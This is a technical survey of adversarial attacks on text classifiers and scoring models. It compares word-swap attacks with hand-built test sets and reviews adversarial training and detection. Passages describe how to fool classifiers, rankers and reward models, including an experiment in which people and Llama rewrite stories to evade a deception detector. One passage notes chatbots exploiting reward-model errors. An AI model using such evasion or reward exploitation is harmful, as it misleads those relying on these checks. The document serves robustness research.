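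Unlike test data built from templates, data collected this way isn't sorted by type of fault. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had to label the development sets by hand afterwards to find out which kinds of inference were hardest for models.

*Dynabench* (2021) turned the procedure into a web platform where people write examples to fool the best current models over several rounds. Static test sets become less useful as models improve, so the platform is meant to keep the data difficult.

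### One review sentence in four versions

Each method would turn the positive sentence "The food was good, and we will come back" into a different kind of test. The outputs below are invented.

| Method | Output | Correct label | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap | The meal was good, and we will come back. | Positive | Whether the prediction depends on a word that has nothing to do with the opinion |
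| Template | I can't say the food was good. | Negative | Whether the classifier can handle one particular construction, here a negation before praise |
| Contrast edit | The food was good once, but we will not come back. | Negative | Whether the prediction changes when the opinion does, although "good" is still there |
| Free rewrite | My son, who eats nothing, asked for seconds, and we have booked again for Friday. | Positive | Whether the classifier recognises praise that contains no word of praise |

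Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as almost the opposite of adversarial examples, because the edit changes the correct label and the model's prediction should change too.

An altered text that fails as an attack can therefore still be useful as a contrast example. Changing "The food was good" to "The food was bad" is a failed attack because it changes the true label, but the new sentence becomes a valid contrast example if someone corrects the label to negative.

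However, correcting the labels of an attack's false successes doesn't produce a useful test of the same classifier. The attack accepted "The food was bad" because the prediction had switched to negative, which is the correct label for the new text. With only two labels, the classifier is right on every such text after the correction. The informative cases are those the attack discards, where a swap reverses the meaning but the classifier's prediction stays the same. To find them, a developer has to collect the masked language model's candidates before the classifier filters them, and have a person label them.

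### Who fixes the label

An attack gives the altered text the original text's label and assumes that the label is still correct. In hand-built test data, a person assigns the label, but people also make mistakes, and the checks for those mistakes vary between datasets.

Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of their first 3,901 cases. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 cases and all those from the same templates, 173 in total, because a badly worded template spoils every sentence made from it. Agreement was high partly because they had left out contentious content such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful.

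For the IMDB contrast set, Gardner and colleagues had researchers label reviews that someone else had edited. The researchers labeled 93.9% of the edited reviews and 94.3% of the originals correctly, so the edits hardly made the task harder for people. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2 on the originals to 88.4 on the edited versions, so expert edits can make a task harder for people.

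Kaushik and colleagues read every rewritten review themselves and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. For sentence pairs, where three other workers checked the labels, they discarded about 9%.

By comparison, readers gave the original label to 85% of BERT-Attack's IMDB outputs and 91% of the unaltered reviews. The checks differ too much to allow a precise ranking of the methods, but the teams behind HateCheck and the crowd rewrites removed the bad items they found, which nobody normally does for an attack's output.

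### Which faults each kind can find

The altered texts differ most clearly from hand-built test data in their use of negation. The recipes for BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE don't replace "not", and adding one wouldn't serve an attack's purpose, since it would usually change the correct label. The attacks therefore can't reproduce the negation tests that commercial services failed 90–100% of the time, unless the original texts already contain such sentences.

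A word-swap attack also can't test whether a classifier can distinguish who did what to whom, because that would require exchanging two words already in the text so that the correct answer changes. CheckList does this with pairs such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?". A RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise duplicate questions labelled such pairs as duplicates every time.

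Some faults involve knowledge of the world. In one of Gardner and colleagues' test sets, based on the MC-TACO dataset, a story describes a man as "a dissolute alcoholic", and the question is how often he drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer until an editor changes the story to give him very healthy habits. RoBERTa's score fell from 38.0% on the original examples to 14.0% on the edited ones. A masked language model might propose a similar change, but only a person can judge how it would affect the answer.

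Hand-built tests cover only what their writers think of. Few people would write a template to check whether a classifier treats "spotless" as an insult, but an attack that tries thousands of words can find out. Even experienced testers miss a lot when they rely on their own ideas. In a two-hour study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 18 participants with experience in language software tested a BERT classifier for duplicate questions. Those without help covered 3.2 abilities on average and found 2.2 serious faults, while those given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates covered 7.8 and found 6.2.

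Both kinds of test can reveal a fault but can't prove that there are none. A classifier that passes all of HateCheck's negation tests may still fail on a phrasing that isn't in them.

### Variety and naturalness

Template sentences are short and repetitive. HateCheck's cases average nine words, and 3,495 of the original 3,901 came from 460 templates. Annotators still marked only 23 cases as unrealistic, none more than once, but realistic cases aren't necessarily typical of what people post.

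Repetition also makes the results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent cases. HateCheck has 133 cases of negated hate, probably from 19 templates with seven groups in each (19 × 7). For an accuracy of 12.8%, the standard error would be 2.9 percentage points if the 133 texts were independent, but about 7.7 if all the sentences from one template succeed or fail together. The classifier still does very badly, but small differences between two classifiers on a single function may be due to chance.

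*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages, dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with a second, harmless meaning because most of the languages have no direct equivalents for these slurs. It also changed the tests of altered spelling for Arabic and Mandarin to suit their scripts.

Reviews rewritten by hand vary more. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the text positions that either had changed, and this fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews. Workers reversed opinions in many ways, such as putting "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", or raising a rating from 3 stars to 8. Of these three edits, word swaps can produce at most the rating change.

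Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes, whether a person or a program makes them. They used a language model to make larger edits while keeping the text similar to the original.

### Dependence on the classifier, and cost

Templates, contrast edits and crowd rewrites don't depend on any particular classifier, so developers can run the same texts on several classifiers and compare the scores. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing because an editor who sees a model's answers starts to tailor the edits to that model. The texts from word-swap attacks and *Adversarial NLI* are hardest for the models they targeted, so a different classifier may look better just because it makes different mistakes.

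The methods also differ in cost:

- Templates are cheapest per text. Participants with templates in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues wrote 13.5 tests on average, with about 198 cases each, so roughly 2,700 texts in two hours.
- Contrast edits took experts one to three minutes each for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Edits for a grammar task took 15 minutes each.
- Crowd rewrites of reviews took about five minutes and cost $0.65. Kaushik and colleagues bought two per review and kept one, which makes $1.30 for each review in the final set, before the time they spent checking.
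- A word swap needs only computing time. At 16 seconds per IMDB review, BERT-Attack would process 1,000 reviews in four and a half hours, but nobody would have read the results.

### Adversarial GLUE, a mixture of both

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines automatically altered texts and hand-built test data in one benchmark. GLUE is a standard collection of language tasks, and the adversarial version covers five of them, including SST-2 and MNLI. Of its 4,978 test items, 85% come from automatic methods, including BERT-Attack, TextFooler and an attack that uses typos. The other 15% come from hand-built sources, including CheckList templates and *Adversarial NLI*.

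Wang and colleagues ran the word-level attacks on three classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa, then filtered the altered texts that fooled their target. Each text also had to fool the other two classifiers and differ from the original in no more than 15% of its words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label. The table shows the results of this filtering for BERT-Attack.

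| | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't fool the other classifiers | 66.9% | 41.8% |
| Too many words changed | 12.0% | 38.6% |
| Too little agreement between readers | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Readers agreed on a different label | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Kept | 10.2% | 3.9% |

Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that around 90% of the automatic examples change the meaning or mislead human readers. Most of the rejected texts were never shown to human readers, and failing to fool a second classifier doesn't indicate whether a text is valid.

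The texts that reached readers give a better estimate. Readers accepted about 48% of BERT-Attack's outputs on SST-2 and 20% on MNLI. For TextFooler the shares were 37% and 22%, and for the typo attack 78% and 65%. The standard was strict, and even some unaltered texts would have failed it, since individual workers were right on only 89% of ordinary SST-2 sentences and 80% of ordinary MNLI pairs. Still, at least half of the word-swapped texts were unclear or wrong after passing two automatic filters.

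Checking also removes much of the cost advantage. If the pay Wang and colleagues describe applies to each batch of ten texts, five readings cost about $0.40 for an SST-2 sentence and $1.00 for an MNLI pair. At the acceptance rates above, each valid swap costs about $0.80 on SST-2 and $5 on MNLI. A crowd worker could rewrite the text from scratch for a similar sum.

Some doubtful items still got through. One of BERT-Attack's published examples changes a film review's phrase "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny". Readers can guess that the review is negative, but a reviewer wouldn't write this.

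### Both kinds of test on the same classifier

*Adversarial GLUE* also shows how individual classifiers do on each kind of item. These are accuracies for six large models:

| | BERT-Attack swaps | CheckList templates | Number problems | *Adversarial NLI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.2% | 16.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% |
| ELECTRA | 48.0% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| RoBERTa | 60.5% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 16.6% |
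| T5 | 64.6% | 69.0% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| ALBERT | 73.5% | 45.6% | 39.7% | 26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 68.0% | 45.1% | 52.1% | 22.8% |

(The number problems are sentence pairs from hand-written rules. A fourth hand-built group has only 57 items.)

With one exception, the hand-built items were harder, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to them. Chance doesn't explain the gaps, since the sampling error in the first column is only about 3.5 percentage points. But the columns differ in more than who made the texts:

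- The first column averages five tasks and the second three, while the last two cover only MNLI. Guessing gives 33% on MNLI's three labels and 50% on a task with two.
- The original texts are different in every column.
- The CheckList items all test negation or the order of events, which are known weak points.
- The word swaps and the *Adversarial NLI* pairs target models built from BERT and RoBERTa, while the CheckList items and the number problems don't target any model.
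- Each row is a single trained model, with no figure for how much the result would vary between training runs.

CheckList contains a smaller comparison. One of its invariance tests replaces neutral words in airline tweets, such as "the" or "that", with words that RoBERTa proposes for the context. The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers each failed on 10.2% of these cases, but they differed widely on the template with a negation at the end, where BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The swap test doesn't search for the worst swap, so it resembles data augmentation more than an attack.

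On IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell to 84.2% on expert edits and to 11.4% under BERT-Attack, but these figures come from separate studies that produced their texts differently. The gap is mostly due to BERT-Attack searching for a version that the classifier gets wrong, while the experts wrote one edit without consulting the classifier.

None of these studies isolates the effect of building texts by hand. To do that, researchers would have to give the human editors and the program the same original texts and the same number of tries against the classifier, have the same readers check all the labels, and repeat the test on several training runs.

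*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues that comes closer. People and automatic attacks both replaced single words to fool a sentiment classifier, and the people could see its responses. Once the altered texts had to keep their meaning and grammar, many of the automatic ones were ruled out, and people and programs were about equally effective. People needed fewer tries to find a valid example. Both made the same kind of edit, so the experiment doesn't cover the negations and rewrites that make hand-built data different.

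### People against a language model

Pfründer and colleagues ran their own contest in May 2026, in which attackers rewrote whole texts instead of swapping words. The target was a ModernBERT classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. The attackers were 330 people and Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model that had done better at the task than Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Each attacker had to make a truthful story look deceptive to the classifier, or a deceptive one look truthful, without changing its meaning. They had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's confidence after each.

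| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in the analysis | 223 | 278 |
| Classifier's accuracy afterwards | 48% | 46% |
| Classifier's AUC afterwards | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Truthful stories that passed as deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Deceptive stories that passed as truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |

People did more than Llama to lower the classifier's AUC, which measures how well it ranks truthful stories above deceptive ones. The 95% intervals for AUC don't overlap (0.51–0.66 for people and 0.71–0.83 for Llama), but the accuracies are almost equal.

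The two measures give different results because Llama made nearly every story look more truthful to the classifier, whatever its instructions were. At the usual cut-off, the classifier then called almost everything truthful, so its accuracy fell sharply. But the truthful stories still tended to score higher than the deceptive ones, so a stricter cut-off could separate many of them again. People's edits raised some scores and lowered others, which mixed up the order of the stories in a way that changing the cut-off can't correct.

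Before the attacks, the classifier's AUC was 0.86 on its whole test set. The attackers received only stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its AUC on those stories was necessarily 1. Both attacks therefore did more damage than a comparison with 0.86 suggests.

People also broke the rules more often than Llama did. Independent readers rated how well each rewrite still fitted a summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but the human ones scored worse, and Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, about a quarter of them. The human attacks were also expensive, at almost £4 per story for a median of 26 minutes' work at £9 an hour.

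### Test sets written by language models

A developer could also ask a large language model to write the test texts, which would be faster than hiring people and allow freer changes than word swaps, but the labels would then depend on whether the model followed the prompt. Llama's results suggest that checking the meaning of each text isn't enough. Its rewrites were faithful to the stories, although 52 of the 330 attacks broke the rule on length. But whether it was told to make a story sound truthful or deceptive, its versions contained more perceptual detail, fewer words about thinking and more complex sentences. If Llama were used to write a test set of truthful stories that sound deceptive, few of them would fit that description. The evidence covers one model from 2024, one type of text and a prompt without examples, and it doesn't measure how often a language model gets the label wrong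 when it writes reviews or news items from scratch. Developers who build a test set this way should have people label a sample without seeing the prompts, and should check that texts with different labels differ in the intended way.

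## Using altered texts to defend a classifier

An attack's output is a set of texts that the classifier gets wrong, and a developer can train on them. Adversarial training has four steps:

1. Train a classifier as usual.
2. Attack it on texts from the training set and collect the altered texts that fool it.
3. Give each altered text the label of its original, add it to the training data and train again.
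4. Attack the new classifier on the test set and compare the result with the old one's.

Li and colleagues used texts altered by BERT-Attack to defend a classifier on MNLI. Its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, and the attack had to change 10.5% of the words instead of 8.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%. But the attack still succeeded on 73% of the pairs that the classifier labelled correctly when they were unaltered, down from 91% without the defence.

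Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with CLARE on AG News, once with all the training data and once with a random tenth of it. They used BERT and a CNN that had not been pre-trained.

| | Accuracy | CLARE's success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all data | 95.0% → 94.8% | 79.1% → 61.1% | 6.1% → 11.2% |
| BERT, a tenth | 92.5% → 92.5% | 96.1% → 83.8% | 5.4% → 13.0% |
| CNN, all data | 91.2% → 90.7% | 92.7% → 82.4% | 5.0% → 5.8% |
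| CNN, a tenth | 83.6% → 85.6% | 99.0% → 95.5% | 5.6% → 5.9% |

Ordinary accuracy improved only for the CNN trained on little data. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with less capacity benefit more from altered examples. The CNN's lack of pre-training could explain the gain equally well, since BERT has already learned which words occur in similar contexts. The same CNN gained the least protection against the attack.

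### Old examples and new attacks

In step 4, a tester might mistakenly reuse the altered texts that fooled the old classifier instead of attacking the new one. Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2022), in *In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, compared the two procedures on five datasets with five attacks, including BAE and BERT-Attack. They trained BERT classifiers on examples from TextFooler. Accuracy rose by an average of 53.7 percentage points on the old altered texts, but by only 6.6 points when they reran the attacks on the new classifier.

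The gap arises because an attack stops as soon as it finds a text that fools its target. That text exploits one weakness of the original classifier, and the retrained one may have others that the attack did not search for. Someone attacking a deployed spam filter faces the retrained version, so the smaller figure is the relevant one.

### Making the attack cheap enough to repeat

A classifier's weaknesses change as it trains, so the developer should ideally attack it again during training. Most attacks are too slow for this. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T for the purpose. Their training minimises

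L(x, y) + α L(x′, y)

where L is the classifier's error on a text, x is the original, x′ is the altered version and y is the original label. They set α to 1, which gives both errors the same weight.

Training starts with one ordinary epoch, followed by three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, the program shuffles the training set and attacks texts, skipping any on which the attack fails, until the number of successes equals 20% of the set. Running the attacks before each epoch saves memory, because the attack's models and the training don't have to share a graphics processor.

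A2T is faster than TextFooler for two reasons. It ranks words by gradient, and it replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with a version of DistilBERT trained to judge similarity. The encoder can take up 9 GB of graphics memory, and DistilBERT needs about a tenth of that. These are the times for attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 |
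| A2T | 5,988 |

Yoo and Qi's IMDB training set has 20,000 reviews, so three adversarial epochs require up to 12,000 altered texts. At these speeds, 12,000 attempts take 20 hours with A2T and 58 with TextFooler, and failed attempts add to both. Attacking more of the training set doesn't necessarily help. When Yoo and Qi varied the share of IMDB reviews attacked from 0% to 100%, the classifier trained at 20% was the most robust.

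### What each kind of training improves

Yoo and Qi compared two versions of the attack. A2T takes its replacement words from a counter-fitted embedding, and A2T-MLM takes them from BERT. They also tested two plain augmentation methods, which don't use the classifier. SSMBA masks random words and fills them in with a masked language model, and back-translation translates a text into German and back into English. All four methods added about the same number of texts.

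They trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, MR, Yelp and SNLI, with three runs for each combination. The averages below, calculated from their published results, cover all eight combinations. "New domain" is accuracy on a different dataset, such as Yelp for a classifier trained on IMDB. Classifiers trained on SNLI were tested on MNLI.

| Added training data | Ordinary test data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
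| None | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| A2T | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| A2T-MLM | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| SSMBA | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| Back-translation | 92.2% | 87.4% |

None of the methods improves ordinary accuracy by more than 0.2 points on average. As Yoo and Qi report, A2T improves accuracy on new domains in six of the eight cases, but every gain is below one point. One loss, 2.2 points for BERT trained on MR and tested on Yelp, is nearly as large as all the gains combined. A2T-MLM lowers both ordinary and new-domain accuracy.

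The next table shows the success rates of six attacks, again averaged over the eight combinations. A lower rate means a better defense. PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet, a hand-built dictionary of meanings. Yoo and Qi ran the last four attacks only on classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training.

| Added training data | A2T | A2T-MLM | TextFooler | BAE | PWWS | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
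| None | 33.0% | 61.7% | 86.4% | 58.7% | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| A2T | 11.7% | 55.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 81.3% | 50.8% |
| A2T-MLM | 26.4% | 33.1% | 82.9% | 46.1% | 82.3% | 53.1% |
| SSMBA | 29.8% | 55.5% | | | | |
| Back-translation | 29.6% | 58.4% | | | | |

Adversarial training protects best against the attack that supplied the examples, but it also helps against attacks that draw their words from a similar source. BAE takes its words from BERT, and training with A2T-MLM protected better against BAE than training with A2T in seven of the eight cases. Against the two synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, the average gains are only about three to six points.

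Yoo and Qi report that adversarial training lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO in all but five of 64 comparisons, but a third of those reductions were smaller than 5% of the original rate. The benefit also depends on the dataset. For BERT, training with A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR. Morris and colleagues found no significant average effect of adversarial training when they tested it on MR.

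Training on SSMBA's random word swaps, which aren't chosen to fool a classifier, protects against A2T-MLM as well as training on A2T's adversarial examples does. However, nearly all of the benefit comes from IMDB, and on MR, SSMBA made RoBERTa slightly more vulnerable. Since random swaps take much less computation to produce, a developer should try them first and then check whether adversarial examples add any protection.

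Synonym lists can also be used to simplify the text. One method, SEM, replaces each word in a synonym group with the group's most frequent member, so swapping synonyms within a group has no effect. In tests by Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues, SEM raised accuracy on texts altered in earlier attacks by more than 45 points. But when the attacks were run again with SEM in place, the classifier did worse than it had without SEM. BAE and BERT-Attack can choose words outside SEM's synonym groups, and the simplified text may give the classifier less information.

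### When the old label is wrong

Adversarial training assumes that the original label is still correct for the altered text. Suppose an attack changes "The food was good" to "The food was bad", and the classifier correctly changes its prediction to "negative". The attack is counted as a success, and the new sentence is added to the training data with the label "positive". Because attacks keep only texts that change the prediction, every text mislabeled this way in a two-label task trains the classifier to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

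Even a small share of wrong labels may harm the classifier. If altered texts equal 20% of the original training set and the word swaps changed the true label of a fifth of them, 3.3% of the enlarged set is mislabelled. Random labelling errors at that rate might do little damage, but these errors are concentrated on the words that decide the label, so they could do more.

Yoo and Qi suspect that A2T-MLM lowers ordinary accuracy because its swaps change the true label more often than A2T's do. The results across datasets are consistent with this. On SNLI, where one word can change the relation between two sentences, training with A2T-MLM lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. On the three sets of reviews, the average loss was 0.8 points. Training with A2T's embedding swaps lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.1 points for BERT and 0.4 for RoBERTa.

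Wrong labels can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. A classifier trained to label "The food was bad" as positive will still predict positive after "good" is swapped for "bad", and the test counts this as a successful defence. Training BERT with A2T-MLM reduced that attack's success rate most on SNLI, from 77.9% to 37.1%, and it also reduced ordinary accuracy most on that dataset. Wrong labels may explain part of BERT-Attack's improvement on MNLI, since readers often gave its altered pairs a different label.

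The same problem can make a better classifier look worse. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on all four datasets and resisted A2T better, but A2T-MLM succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT. Yoo and Qi suggest that when a swap changed the true label, RoBERTa more often predicted the new label correctly, and that the test counted these correct answers as errors.

People can remove the bad examples before training, but this is expensive if the attack runs before every epoch. Altering 20% of MR's 8,500 training sentences would produce 1,700 texts. At about $0.80 per valid swap, the estimate for BERT-Attack's sentences in Adversarial GLUE, each round would cost almost $1,400. Requiring a minimum similarity between the old and new word is cheaper and removes most antonyms.

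### Training on counterfactual data

In the crowdsourced rewrites by Kaushik and colleagues, a person reverses the opinion in a text, and the label changes with it. Training on these counterfactual examples teaches a classifier to change its answer when the opinion changes, while adversarial training teaches it to keep its answer when the wording changes but the label doesn't. A classifier needs both abilities, and adversarial examples with wrong labels weaken its ability to recognize a changed opinion.

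Classifiers trained only on original reviews, or only on rewritten ones, had apparently learned clues, such as a film's genre, that failed on the other kind. If the training data contain both versions of each review, genre no longer predicts the label, because one version praises the film and the other criticizes it. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on both kinds were nearly as accurate on each as classifiers trained on that kind alone.

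Training on counterfactual data should also help on new domains, since a film's genre doesn't help classify restaurant reviews. It may remove some weaknesses that word swaps exploit, but a rewrite that reverses the opinion doesn't teach the classifier that "spotless" and "perfect" are both praise. Neither the CLARE experiment nor Yoo and Qi's includes counterfactual data, so there is no direct comparison of counterfactual training and word-swap training under attack.

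Counterfactual data cost more to produce, but developers can reuse them for other classifiers. Rewriting 4,000 reviews, the number A2T adds in one epoch on IMDB, would cost $5,200 at $1.30 per accepted review. Even a few hundred rewrites make a useful test set, because a drop in accuracy on them after adversarial training would suggest that the classifier has learned to ignore changes of meaning.

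### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Many language models give a text a score instead of a label. A retriever scores how well passages match a search query by comparing vectors, and a reranker processes the query and each passage together to rank the best matches. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, usually to train the chatbot. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied adversarial training for all three in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

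The attacks edit a text that should score low. An attack succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. One attack swaps in words suggested by ModernBERT, a masked language model. Others make simple edits such as misspellings, or use gradients to choose swaps. The search keeps up to 16 altered texts at a time and can make up to 512 edits. In a separate test, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises.

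For the edited texts and inserted sentences, the training adds a penalty to the usual error:

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only if the altered text scores higher than the original. This assumes less than treating the label as unchanged, because the model may still lower the score when an edit makes the text worse.

The most robust models generally came from combining four kinds of training: simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted text and small changes to the model's internal word vectors. Tamber and colleagues used masked-model swaps only for testing. The table shows the effect of the combined training.

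| | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of masked-model swaps | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Average edits needed | 34 → 44 | 88 → 116 | 49 → 83 |
| Success of inserted sentences | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |
| Score on ordinary tasks | 57.0 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 62.4 | 63.3 → 62.9 |

(Failed attacks count as 512 edits. The last row measures ranking quality for the first two models and accuracy for the reward model.)

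The training made masked-model attacks slower but rarely stopped them. The same models would have looked much safer under a small enough limit on edits, as Tamber and colleagues show for simple edits against the retriever. Training against one kind of attack also gave little protection against others. Training the reranker only on inserted text almost eliminated successful insertions but made swaps slightly easier.

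More robust reward models helped in training chatbots, which can learn to exploit a reward model's errors and get high scores for poor answers. A language model judge preferred the answers of a chatbot trained with the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and those of one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39–43%, and the rest were ties.

Tamber and colleagues also remark that masked-model swaps tend to produce much more readable text than gradient-guided ones. In one of their examples, the goal is to make a passage about trees rank first for the question of whether caffeine is a narcotic. After 40 gradient-guided swaps, the passage contains the phrase "elusive roots handcuffs the beat". After 113 masked-model swaps, it contains "rats rapidly begin craving coffee". The second version is closer to English, but the remark rests on examples, and nobody rated the texts.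 The masked-model attack also doesn't check that the altered passage stays similar to the original, and by the end half of the passage has moved away from trees and toward the subject of the question.

### Rewriting or checking texts before classification

A masked language model can also defend a classifier without retraining it. Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues rewrite each incoming text ten times and take the classifier's majority prediction. For each rewrite, their program masks 20% of the text at random, favouring words with a large gradient, and BERT fills the gaps. This raised accuracy by 17.3 points when the attacks ran against the defended classifier, compared with 6.6 for adversarial training. The choice of words must be random because masking every opinion word in a review could lead BERT to write the opposite opinion. The method runs BERT and the classifier ten times each for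 every text.

Another option is to detect altered texts and reject them. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) mask each word in turn and have a masked language model predict it again. An ordinary text usually keeps its label when one word changes, but an adversarial example often depends on a few unusual words, and its label changes when one of them is replaced. The detector flags a text if the share of label changes is above a threshold. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients and tries three predictions for each. A 43-word news item then needs 39 altered versions instead of 129. For BERT classifiers, this version was right on 94.0–97.9% of AG News items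 and 93.3–95.7% of IMDB reviews, depending on the attack. On SST-2's shorter texts, it was right 86.8% of the time against TextFooler.

Half of the texts in these tests were adversarial, a far higher share than most services would see. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 incoming texts are altered, and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of the altered texts and 95% of the ordinary ones. It would catch 95 altered texts but also flag 495 ordinary ones, so about five out of six warnings would be false. The tests covered two synonym attacks, PWWS and TextFooler, and two that alter characters, but not BAE, BERT-Attack or CLARE. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about the detector would need a lot of effort to evade it, but they didn't test such an attack.
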